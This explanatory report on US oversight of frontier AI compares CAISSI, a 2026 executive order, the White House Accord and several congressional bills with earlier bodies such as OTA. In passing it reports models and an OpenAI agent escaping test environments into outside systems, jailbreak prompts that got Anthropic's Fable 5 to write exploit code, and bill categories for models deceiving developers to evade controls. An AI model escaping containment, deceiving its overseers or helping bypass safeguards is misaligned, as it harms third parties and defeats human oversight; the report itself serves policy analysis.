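# A public, bipartisan and company-independent body to oversee advanced AI

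## What would a public, bipartisan, company-independent AI body be, and who oversees advanced AI now?

A public, bipartisan, company-independent AI body would be a government-funded institution that neither major political party nor the companies building advanced AI control. It would oversee frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the developers that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. "Oversight body" here means any institution that advises on, investigates, tests or regulates such models. The United States has no oversight body that is public, bipartisan and company-independent. It has a testing centre in the Commerce Department, a task force of senior officials who report to the president, voluntary promises from six companies, and some older laws that officials have started to use in new ways.

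One reason for wanting more than the current oversight is distrust of the companies. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, complained that most of what outsiders know about a frontier model comes from the firm that sells it. Another reason is distrust of government, because an official with the power to hold back models could use it against one company and let its rival release freely. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that critics of the Trump administration feared this.

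### Three tests of independence

The word "independent" covers several things that can come apart, so it helps to ask about them separately:

- Money: who pays for the body, and who can stop paying?
- Appointment: who picks its leaders, who can remove them, and on what grounds?
- Company ties: what seats, money, staff or access does the body get from developers?

Developers' money could fund the body through a levy imposed by Congress or through voluntary donations, but developers could withhold only the donations after an unwelcome report. Independence also depends on access, which is easier to overlook. A frontier model runs on computers that its developer owns or rents, so outsiders with no legal right to examine it need the developer's permission. If they will need permission again next year, they have a reason to keep the developer happy.

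A hypothetical Frontier AI Board has six members, three from each party, on fixed terms that the president cannot cut short. The Treasury covers its whole budget, but the board can test only the models that developers agree to lend. Its funding is public and its appointments are bipartisan, but it is not independent of companies, because a developer that disliked the last report can decline to lend the next model. If the board instead had a legal right to every model, but the president could dismiss its members at will, it would no longer depend on developers' cooperation but would be open to pressure from the White House.

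In the United States, how a public body's leaders are appointed depends largely on its legal form. An agency is an office of the executive branch, usually under a single head whom the president chooses and can dismiss. A commission is a board whose members decide by vote and serve fixed, overlapping terms. Congress often balances a commission politically by limiting how many seats one party may hold. For example, no party may hold more than three of the five seats on the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. An advisory committee is a panel, mostly of outsiders, that gives nonbinding advice to an agency or the president.

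"Bipartisan" also only fits a country with two major parties. Elsewhere the nearest equivalent is cross-party appointment. In Germany, for example, a constitutional judge needs a two-thirds vote in one chamber of parliament, which in practice requires support from rival parties. A cap on each party's seats stops one party from filling the whole board, but it falls well short of ensuring neutrality because members can still vote as partisans.

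### Five jobs, and how much independence each needs

How much all this matters depends on what the body is for. It could do any of five jobs, alone or in combination:

- Advise: explain to Congress and the president what frontier models can do, and recommend a response. The advice is worth little unless both parties trust it, but company experts can take part if they declare their interests, since nobody has to act on what they say.
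- Investigate: work out what happened after an accident, or after a model has broken into someone's systems. Investigators need company records as of right. They also need some distance from government, because an agency's own decision may turn out to be among the causes.
- Set standards: write down which tests a developer should run and which safeguards are good enough. Much of the knowledge sits inside the companies, so a complete separation would probably produce poor standards. The risk is that large developers write rules they already meet and newcomers cannot afford.
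- Test: examine the models themselves, ideally before release. Access and skilled staff matter most here, and developers have plenty of both.
- License or block: decide whether a developer may release a model at all.

Independence looks most valuable in licensing, but it is also hardest to defend there. A decision to block a model can cost a company billions of dollars, so both the company and its competitors have strong reasons to pressure whoever makes it. But many people would want an elected president to answer for a decision that large, and a board outside the president's control weakens that accountability, a problem that doesn't arise if the board only gives advice.

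The heads of three leading developers are split along these lines. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency with the power to block releases from the start. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, with reviews that are voluntary at first. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposes a US-led international forum to certify companies and countries. All three want outside testing before release, but they disagree about whether government should be the sole overseer.

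### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The closest thing the United States has to a public tester of advanced AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change of name on 3 June 2025. NIST (2025) confirmed that the centre would stay within the agency. Carvao (2025) read the change as a shift of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation", while MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Lutnick had ruled out regulation a few days before the announcement, telling an audience in May, "We're not going to regulate it," according to ETCentric's *Safety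 Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

In September 2026, President Trump ordered every federal department and agency to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". As a result, by mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its latest name. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still do not follow the order.

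Its duties barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government. Its staff make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of what models can do, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They also assess foreign models, help industry write voluntary standards, and represent the country abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. These jobs are awkward to combine, because the same office examines the companies' products and helps protect the companies from other countries' rules.

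Of the three tests, CAISI does best on funding, because it is part of a federal department. Its leaders are ordinary executive-branch officials with no party balance among them, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of them would soon answer to White House officials. On company ties, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the centre has agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release, but these are voluntary, so the centre depends on the developers' consent.

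### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The second Trump administration mostly opposed new rules for AI in its first year. Concern about models that can find and exploit weaknesses in software changed that, at least in part. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Latham & Watkins (2026) divide it into three areas: stronger cybersecurity for federal systems and critical infrastructure, a voluntary arrangement for the government to see frontier models before release, and a direction to the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing existing law.

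Under the voluntary arrangement, usually called pre-release access, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency develop benchmarks for deciding which models qualify, as Roll Call (2026) reported. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Pillsbury. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer may also work with officials to choose those partners, so that people who defend power grids or banks can see the model early.

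Thirty days was something of a compromise. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version also added the Commerce Secretary to the consultations.

The order requires agencies to design the arrangement but does not bind developers. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes the clause that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House went further on social media and denied that it was overseeing AI models at all (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*).

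### Two interventions in one month

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two versions of Anthropic's newest frontier model, which the company had released on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was meant for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was meant for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. The controls barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use either version, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the department's action the first known American use of export-control powers of its kind.

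According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a report by Amazon researchers triggered the controls. The researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, thought them extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5, 18 days after imposing them. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's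 Fable 5* (2026) supports this timetable.

It is hard to say whether the department was right, because nearly all the technical detail comes from Anthropic, whose product was at issue. Anthropic complained at the time that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Hadfield wrote in the Washington Examiner that "we have no neutral way to settle it". She has a stake in the answer because she helped develop a rival scheme of licensed private verifiers, but her description is accurate, since the government both made the accusation and decided when the case was over.

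Before Anthropic's case had ended, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Quartz (2026) reported that there would be 20 initial partners and that officials would approve customers one at a time. OpenAI agreed, called the step voluntary, and said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

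The restriction ended in early July, after CAISI tested the model and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had given its approval. A White House official denied it, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking to the administration, and praised the government's technical abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

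The official and the source may both have been right, since no law required permission and OpenAI still waited until the administration was content. But the request reached OpenAI less than two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's best models offline, so "voluntary" overstates how free OpenAI was to refuse. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, argued that the country now had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules, as Roytburg and Nolan reported. The case for the government is that it faced a new kind of security risk with no procedure in place, acted quickly, and ended its intervention within weeks. That is a fair defence of its actions in June, but a weaker defence of having no published criteria and no appeal the next time.

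### The Accord and its deadlines

Over the summer several developers disclosed that their models had reached outside test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems. On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should, under its terms, have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

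1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and use;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
4. an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that repairs happen.

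Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Duball pointed out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it has no enforcement mechanism. Trump doubted that outsiders could do much better, telling reporters that it is very hard for somebody to come in and get into such complex models. Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the Accord made industry self-regulation the official American answer to the summer's failures, with only a vague reference to future laws. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, saw that as a mostly positive step that left other questions open in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Amodei signed the Accord and called it "a start".

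Of the existing layers of oversight, the external auditor most resembles an oversight body, but it does badly on the three tests. Each developer chooses and pays the auditor that examines it. The board committee may be independent of management, but its members still owe their duties to the company.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal efforts on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. All four report to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to *Trump Forms 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate Federal Efforts* (Edwards, 2026). The force is a public body, but it is not designed to be bipartisan or independent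 of the president.

The Accord had no deadlines until the task force met the six companies on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then. All of this remains voluntary, and auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

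### What a developer must obey

Very little of this binds developers. A company could refuse to sign an agreement with CAISSI, withhold a model from the NSA and miss every deadline under the Accord without breaking any federal rule that these arrangements created. The export-control directive against Anthropic was different because it rested on powers the Commerce Department already had. Officials have other such powers, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* lists the Defense Production Act, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection authority among the more promising. Congress wrote none of these as a system for judging AI models. They let officials act against a developer in particular circumstances, but give no one the standing job of finding out whether a model is safe.

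Bills now before Congress would create such an oversight role. For now, the standing duties written for frontier developers come from the states. California, New York and Illinois require them to publish a safety framework and disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. Hadfield objects in the Washington Examiner that these laws leave the companies to evaluate their own work.

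## Which public bodies have been proposed?

Most of the bodies members of Congress have proposed would be offices inside existing departments, run by officials the president or a Cabinet secretary picks. Outside Congress, scholars and former officials have suggested a standing commission, a temporary inquiry and a federal clearinghouse for auditors. Only one of these plans, from 2023, fixes how many seats each party gets, and it would have created a temporary advisory panel.

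### A regulatory commission

*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes a commission with five members and a chair. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, set out the plan in 16 short notes that he called "preliminary, incomplete, and tentative". He prefers five members to a single head because a group deliberates more and brings more views to the top of the agency.

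Sunstein is definite about most of the commission's powers. It could investigate, require regular reports from AI companies, write rules and fine companies that break them. It could also issue emergency orders against an imminent or catastrophic threat. Courts could review the fines and the rules, and probably the emergency orders too. He also suggests a first report on AI's dangers within 90 days, perhaps in classified and public versions.

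He is much less sure about licensing and about whether the law should make AI companies pay for the commission, writing of both, "This is not clear." He sees a good argument for keeping the commission independent of the president, but thinks Congress probably lacks the power to do it, because the Supreme Court has recently rejected most independent agencies and clearly spared only the Federal Reserve. His fallback is a public promise from the president to remove members only for cause, which he admits nobody could enforce. The promise might restrain the president who made it, since breaking it would be news, but it would do little to restrain the next one.

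The notes set no limit on members from one party, so a president could in time fill all five seats with allies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of Sunstein's models, allows no more than three of its five members to come from the same party, so a close copy of it would also have party balance. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for an AI agency like the nuclear commission.

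Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, wants a Cabinet department to police the AI industry. His September bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban artificial superintelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any person. A Cabinet secretary answers directly to the president, so the plan would give AI oversight high rank but almost no independence from the White House.

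### Offices inside a department

In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed an independent oversight body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose AI models. Under their framework, published by Blumenthal's office, a company would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting harmful incidents to get a licence. The body could have audited applicants, and its staff would have worked under strict conflict-of-interest rules.

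Two years later the same senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would put an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Energy Department. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the program's tests as mandatory for any developer whose systems exceed a set threshold of computing power. The Energy Department has some appeal as a host because its national laboratories already employ scientists with security clearances and run some of the world's fastest computers. But a program inside the department would be less independent of the president than the body the senators had proposed earlier.

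The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have written an existing testing centre, CAISI (now CAISSI), into law. The Commerce Secretary would have appointed its director (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Writing the centre into law would have made it more secure, because a department can reshape or close an office that no law requires it to keep.

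The draft included $100 million a year for the centre. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the money would have paid for setting standards and building a system of independent verification organisations, which are private auditors that the government licenses to check developers' safety work. These organisations would have audited models after training, and no federal agency could have vetoed a release.

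Seven weeks after the draft, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced its Commerce provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and added a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Commerce Secretary would appoint this officer, who would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the auditors. The officer would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, including those on the minimum contents of a developer's safety framework and the licensing of auditors.

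Developers would have to report four kinds of critical incident:

- someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or gains access to them without permission;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. That seems sensible, because otherwise developers who looked hardest for deception would have the most to report.

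The bill won praise from people who work on AI safety. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bill. Such a collection is bound to be favorable, but several of these supporters also asked for changes. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, for example, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

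Trahan's revised version, published in November, goes further on that point by setting a federal floor that lets states keep stricter rules. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision also adds a new category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor without human help.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. His plan includes 45 days of access to models, compared with 30 days in Trump's voluntary arrangement, and deadlines of 30 days and 72 hours for reporting incidents. His Secure AI Development Act, introduced on 21 July, would set up testing before deployment. On the same day, OpenAI took responsibility for an agent that had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems, including those of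 the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

That agent was using, among other things, an advanced prototype that OpenAI had not released. A law that covers only public releases could miss a case like this, because the damage happened during the company's own evaluation.

### The three newest bills

By early December, three bills proposed giving the Commerce Department much more power than CAISSI has now. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two newer bills, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a new regulator in the department to run an evaluation system and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

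Representatives Don Beyer (Democrat, Virginia), Sara Jacobs (Democrat, California) and Celeste Maloy (Republican, Utah) proposed the SAFE AI Act. They published an outline on 19 November and draft text on 2 December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

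Of the three proposals, this one gives public officials the most direct access to the models. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before the company used it internally or released it. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties.

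CAISSI would gain a power that no other bill in the comparison grants. It could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to developing them. It could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

They object mainly to the timetable, because most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. The emergency powers would start almost at once, so until the rest took effect, the Secretary could halt a model without the resident evaluators or federal standards that should inform such a decision. Something similar happened in June, when the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline with no published criteria.

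Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Schiff (2026) had argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and a law requiring every company to accept them. The bill goes further and would create a full licensing system, under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organisations would do the testing, as they would under the FRONTIER Act.

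Hashim and colleagues see this as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. A statute could make the process fairer by setting public criteria and giving companies a way to appeal. But the MONITOR Act would give licensing, the job most exposed to political pressure, to a department whose head the president can fire at will. Still, this keeps an elected president answerable for licensing, and the Supreme Court's recent rulings give Congress reason to doubt that a more independent licensing board would survive a legal challenge.

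The FRONTIER Act is the least strict of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards. Its rules on safety frameworks would specify what a developer's plan must contain, but not how safe a model must be.

The bills also differ on whether the people who test models should regulate them. The SAFE AI Act gives both jobs to the testing centre. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the centre should supply methods that government and industry both respect, while other officials handle licensing and enforcement. Separating the jobs probably makes it easier for company engineers to speak frankly to testers, but it causes delay because a tester who finds something alarming must persuade somebody else to act.

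### Bipartisan bills and bipartisan boards

In a press release, "bipartisan" usually means that a bill has sponsors from both parties, whereas a board is bipartisan if the law divides its seats between the parties or caps each party's share. Sponsors from both parties help a bill through Congress, but they have no say in who runs the agency afterwards.

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the original FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), but the bill would not have created a bipartisan regulator. One Cabinet secretary would have chosen a single person for the role, so every official from the regulator to the White House could have belonged to the president's party.

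The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three newest bills with a sponsor from each party, but it too gives its strongest power to the Commerce Secretary alone. Warner's plan involves a board, but has no known limit on how many members can come from one party. A bill with sponsors from only one party could still create an evenly split commission.

### A temporary commission of inquiry

A commission of inquiry studies a problem, reports and closes. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes that Congress set up a bipartisan one for AI and give it six months to produce a first report. Its members would include the congressional leaders of the relevant committees, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public interest and of business, including AI developers. Zoë Baird was senior counselor for technology to Gina Raimondo, President Biden's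 Commerce Secretary.

Baird gives the commission four questions:

1. What should the federal government do about AI, and what capacity does it have or need?
2. What should developers, and the companies that deploy their models, be responsible for, and how should government enforce it?
3. How should developers, agencies and allied countries share information about risks?
4. Which international agreements, including with China, are most urgent?

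She thinks Congress should require resident independent reviewers and government safety reviews right away, without waiting for the answers.

Baird's precedents are the commission that rethought the intelligence agencies after the Cold War and the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. They support the idea that a commission can prepare Congress to reorganise government, but they are weaker evidence for the six-month deadline. The group she cites as having produced a blueprint in six months was a task force of the Markle Foundation, a private organisation that she led at the time. The official 9/11 Commission incorporated the task force's recommendations over the following 20 months.

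The plan calls for a bipartisan commission but gives no numbers for either party. The National AI Commission Act of 2023 specified 20 members, with each party choosing ten. Representatives Ted Lieu and Anna Eshoo, both Democrats, and Ken Buck, a Republican, proposed the bill. The commission would have reviewed the federal approach to AI and recommended any new office the government needed. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

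An even split suits an advisory body because a ten-to-ten deadlock would, at worst, produce two sets of recommendations. A deadlocked licensing board could leave a dangerous model on the market or keep a safe one off it. The developers' seats in Baird's plan matter less on a panel that only advises, but they would still let companies help design their future regulator.

### A clearinghouse for auditors

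Several of these plans rely on private auditors. A government licence does not by itself determine who picks the auditor for each job. If developers choose their own auditors, the plans share a weakness with the Accord.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would fund the system through fees. Assigning auditors goes further than financial auditing, where a government-supervised board oversees accountants but each company hires its own.

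Garcia and Siegel Singh chose this form partly because they believe two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. They argue that agencies are therefore now most useful as supervisors of private experts. The argument has some merit, because a president who pressured the clearinghouse could change its standards or leaders but would find it harder to rewrite the findings of a dozen separate firms. The clearinghouse would still be a federal body, though, and a hostile president could have it accredit only friendly auditors.

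The scheme's weak point is that its fee is opt-in. A developer that disliked its assigned auditor could leave and stop paying, unless Congress or large customers made participation a condition of doing business.

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Host | Head or board | Main powers | Start | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Regulatory Commission, 2026 | New commission | Five members with a chair | Rules, reports, fines, emergency orders; licensing undecided | First report perhaps within 90 days | Academic proposal |
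| Department of Artificial Intelligence, 2026 | New Cabinet department | Cabinet secretary | Policing the industry; the bill also bans superintelligence | – | Independent |
| AI Safety Board, 2026 | Commerce | Board | 45-day model access, incident reports | – | Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act, 2026 | Commerce | Commerce Secretary, with CAISSI | Testing inside companies, standards, blocking, limits on pace | Emergency powers almost at once, most others after 18 months | Two Democrats, one Republican |
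| MONITOR Act, 2026 | Commerce | New regulator | Licensing before release | – | Democrat |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Commerce | Under Secretary | Rules, incident reports, licensing of auditors | Three sets of rules within 180 days | Three Republicans, three Democrats |
| FRONTIER Act, revised November 2026 | Commerce | New regulator | Evaluations by private verifiers, blocking | – | Democrat |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Commerce | Director of CAISI | Standards, oversight of auditors; no veto | – | One Republican, one Democrat |
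| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Energy | Programme in the department | Compulsory tests before release | – | One Republican, one Democrat |
| Baird's commission, 2026 | Congress | Mixed public and private panel | Advice | First report in six months | Former official's proposal |
| National AI Commission Act, 2023 | Temporary commission | 20 members | Advice | Lapsed | Both parties |
| Evaluation clearinghouse, 2026 | Federal government | – | Accrediting and assigning auditors | – | Think-tank proposal |

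Congress normally funds an office in a department through annual appropriations, so such an office does well on the first test of independence unless its law provides otherwise. The scores below assume this kind of funding. The two versions of the FRONTIER Act are scored together because they differ more in powers than in independence.

| Proposal | Money | Appointment and party balance | Company ties |
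|---|---|---|---|
| AI Regulatory Commission | Good, even with a compulsory levy | Partial: several members, but no party cap and doubtful protection from removal | Good: legal power to investigate and demand reports |
| Department of Artificial Intelligence | Good | Poor: the president picks the secretary | Unclear |
| AI Safety Board | Good | Partial: a board, but no known party cap | Fairly good: a set period with each model |
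| SAFE AI Act | Good | Poor: the president can dismiss the Secretary | Good: public employees test the models |
| MONITOR Act | Good | Poor: the regulator sits under the Secretary | Partial: private firms do the testing |
| FRONTIER Act | Good | Poor: the regulator sits under the Secretary | Partial: private firms do the testing |
| Great American AI Act draft | Good: $100 million a year | Poor: the Secretary appoints the director | Partial: private firms do the audits |
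| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Good | Poor: the programme sits under the Energy Secretary | Good: developers must take part |
| Baird's commission | Unclear | Partial: bipartisan, with no fixed split | Partial: developers hold seats |
| National AI Commission Act | Good | Good: each party picks ten members | Partial: industry experts could serve |
| Evaluation clearinghouse | Poor: developers can opt out of the fees | Unclear | Good: developers do not choose their auditors |

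A good score for company ties calls for some caution. Evaluators who work daily in a developer's offices see more than visitors do, but they may also come to share the developer's view of acceptable risk or hope for a job there. Of these plans, the 2023 Hawley-Blumenthal framework addressed this danger most explicitly, through conflict-of-interest rules for staff.

None of the plans both requires access to models and divides the board's seats between the parties by law. Sunstein's commission could do both if it added the nuclear commission's limit of three members from one party and the SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators. The president might still be able to dismiss members, and could then replace stubborn members of the other party with more agreeable ones from that party without breaking the limit.

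## What do earlier science advisers and safety regulators show?

Congress has tried most of the designs in these bills on other technologies. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised lawmakers until 1995 under a board split evenly between the parties. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors before they run. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers do much of their own certification.

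### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because Congress got most of its technical advice from the executive branch, whose proposals it was supposed to judge. Charles Mosher, a Republican representative, complained in the House debate that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

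Twelve legislators governed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA): three senators and three representatives from each party. They hired a director for up to six years, whom they could dismiss early, and could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. Federal agencies had to give OTA the information it asked for, but the law barred it from running laboratories or test facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. An AI office under the same rules could read other people's evaluations of a model but could not run its own.

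A study usually began with a joint request from a committee's chair and senior minority member. OTA staff checked that they had the resources and that interest was broad and bipartisan, and the board decided whether to go ahead. Staff then assembled a panel of experts and interested parties, which met two or three times. Staff wanted a wide range of views and did not try to get the panel to agree. Outside experts reviewed the draft, and the board authorised its release. According to Princeton University's *The Assessment Process*, a study usually took one to two years. The reports compared options for Congress but did not recommend one.

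OTA produced about 750 assessments, papers and other documents this way. Its budget rose from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, when it had about 200 staff.

OTA was caught up in party politics at first, even though its board was evenly split. Board members had their own aides working inside the office. By 1977 the founding director had resigned, a *New York Times* columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and Congress had cut the budget. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), the solution was to distance the board from the office's daily work. The board gave up its say over hiring and over who sat on advisory panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, made a priority of avoiding partisan fights. The even split had stopped either party from running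 OTA alone, but the office won trust only after the board stepped back.

OTA's hardest test came in 1984, when one of its papers cast doubt on the missile-defence system that President Reagan wanted. Three outside analysts reviewed the paper and supported it, and Gibbons refused the Pentagon's request to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some of the staff of trying to discredit the system, though it also found OTA's quality controls as careful as those of its sister agencies. Some Republicans never forgave the office, but in 1988 the Associated Press called OTA a "nonpartisan player" in a headline.

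In 1995 a new Republican majority, looking for savings, ended OTA's funding. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, praised OTA's professionals but argued that other agencies did the same work. A failed rescue plan would have cut 50 of OTA's 190 jobs, reduced its budget from $22 million to $15 million and moved it into the Congressional Research Service.

Packard's argument looks weaker now because Congress later paid the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its auditor, to build up a similar service. By 2019 GAO had 49 analysts in its technology office and planned to have 140. The complaint that OTA was slow had more merit. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, recalled that reports too often arrived well after Congress had made its decisions.

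Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) offers a more awkward explanation: OTA's neutrality earned it few enemies but also no constituency willing to fight for it. The Federation of American Scientists similarly blames a lack of demand, since too few members used the office. This seems to best explain why such a cheap and fairly well-regarded body disappeared in a single budget round.

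Congress never repealed OTA's founding law, so it could revive the office by voting money and appointing a board. The House approved $6 million in 2019, but the final budget left it out. That same year, a study ordered by Congress recommended a new science adviser instead (Thomas, 2019, *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office*). A national commission on biotechnology has since drafted bills for two alternatives to reviving OTA. One would create an adviser's office (NSCEB, 2026, *Tech CONNECT Act fact sheet*), and the other would give GAO's technology office a permanent legal basis (NSCEB, 2026, *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet*).

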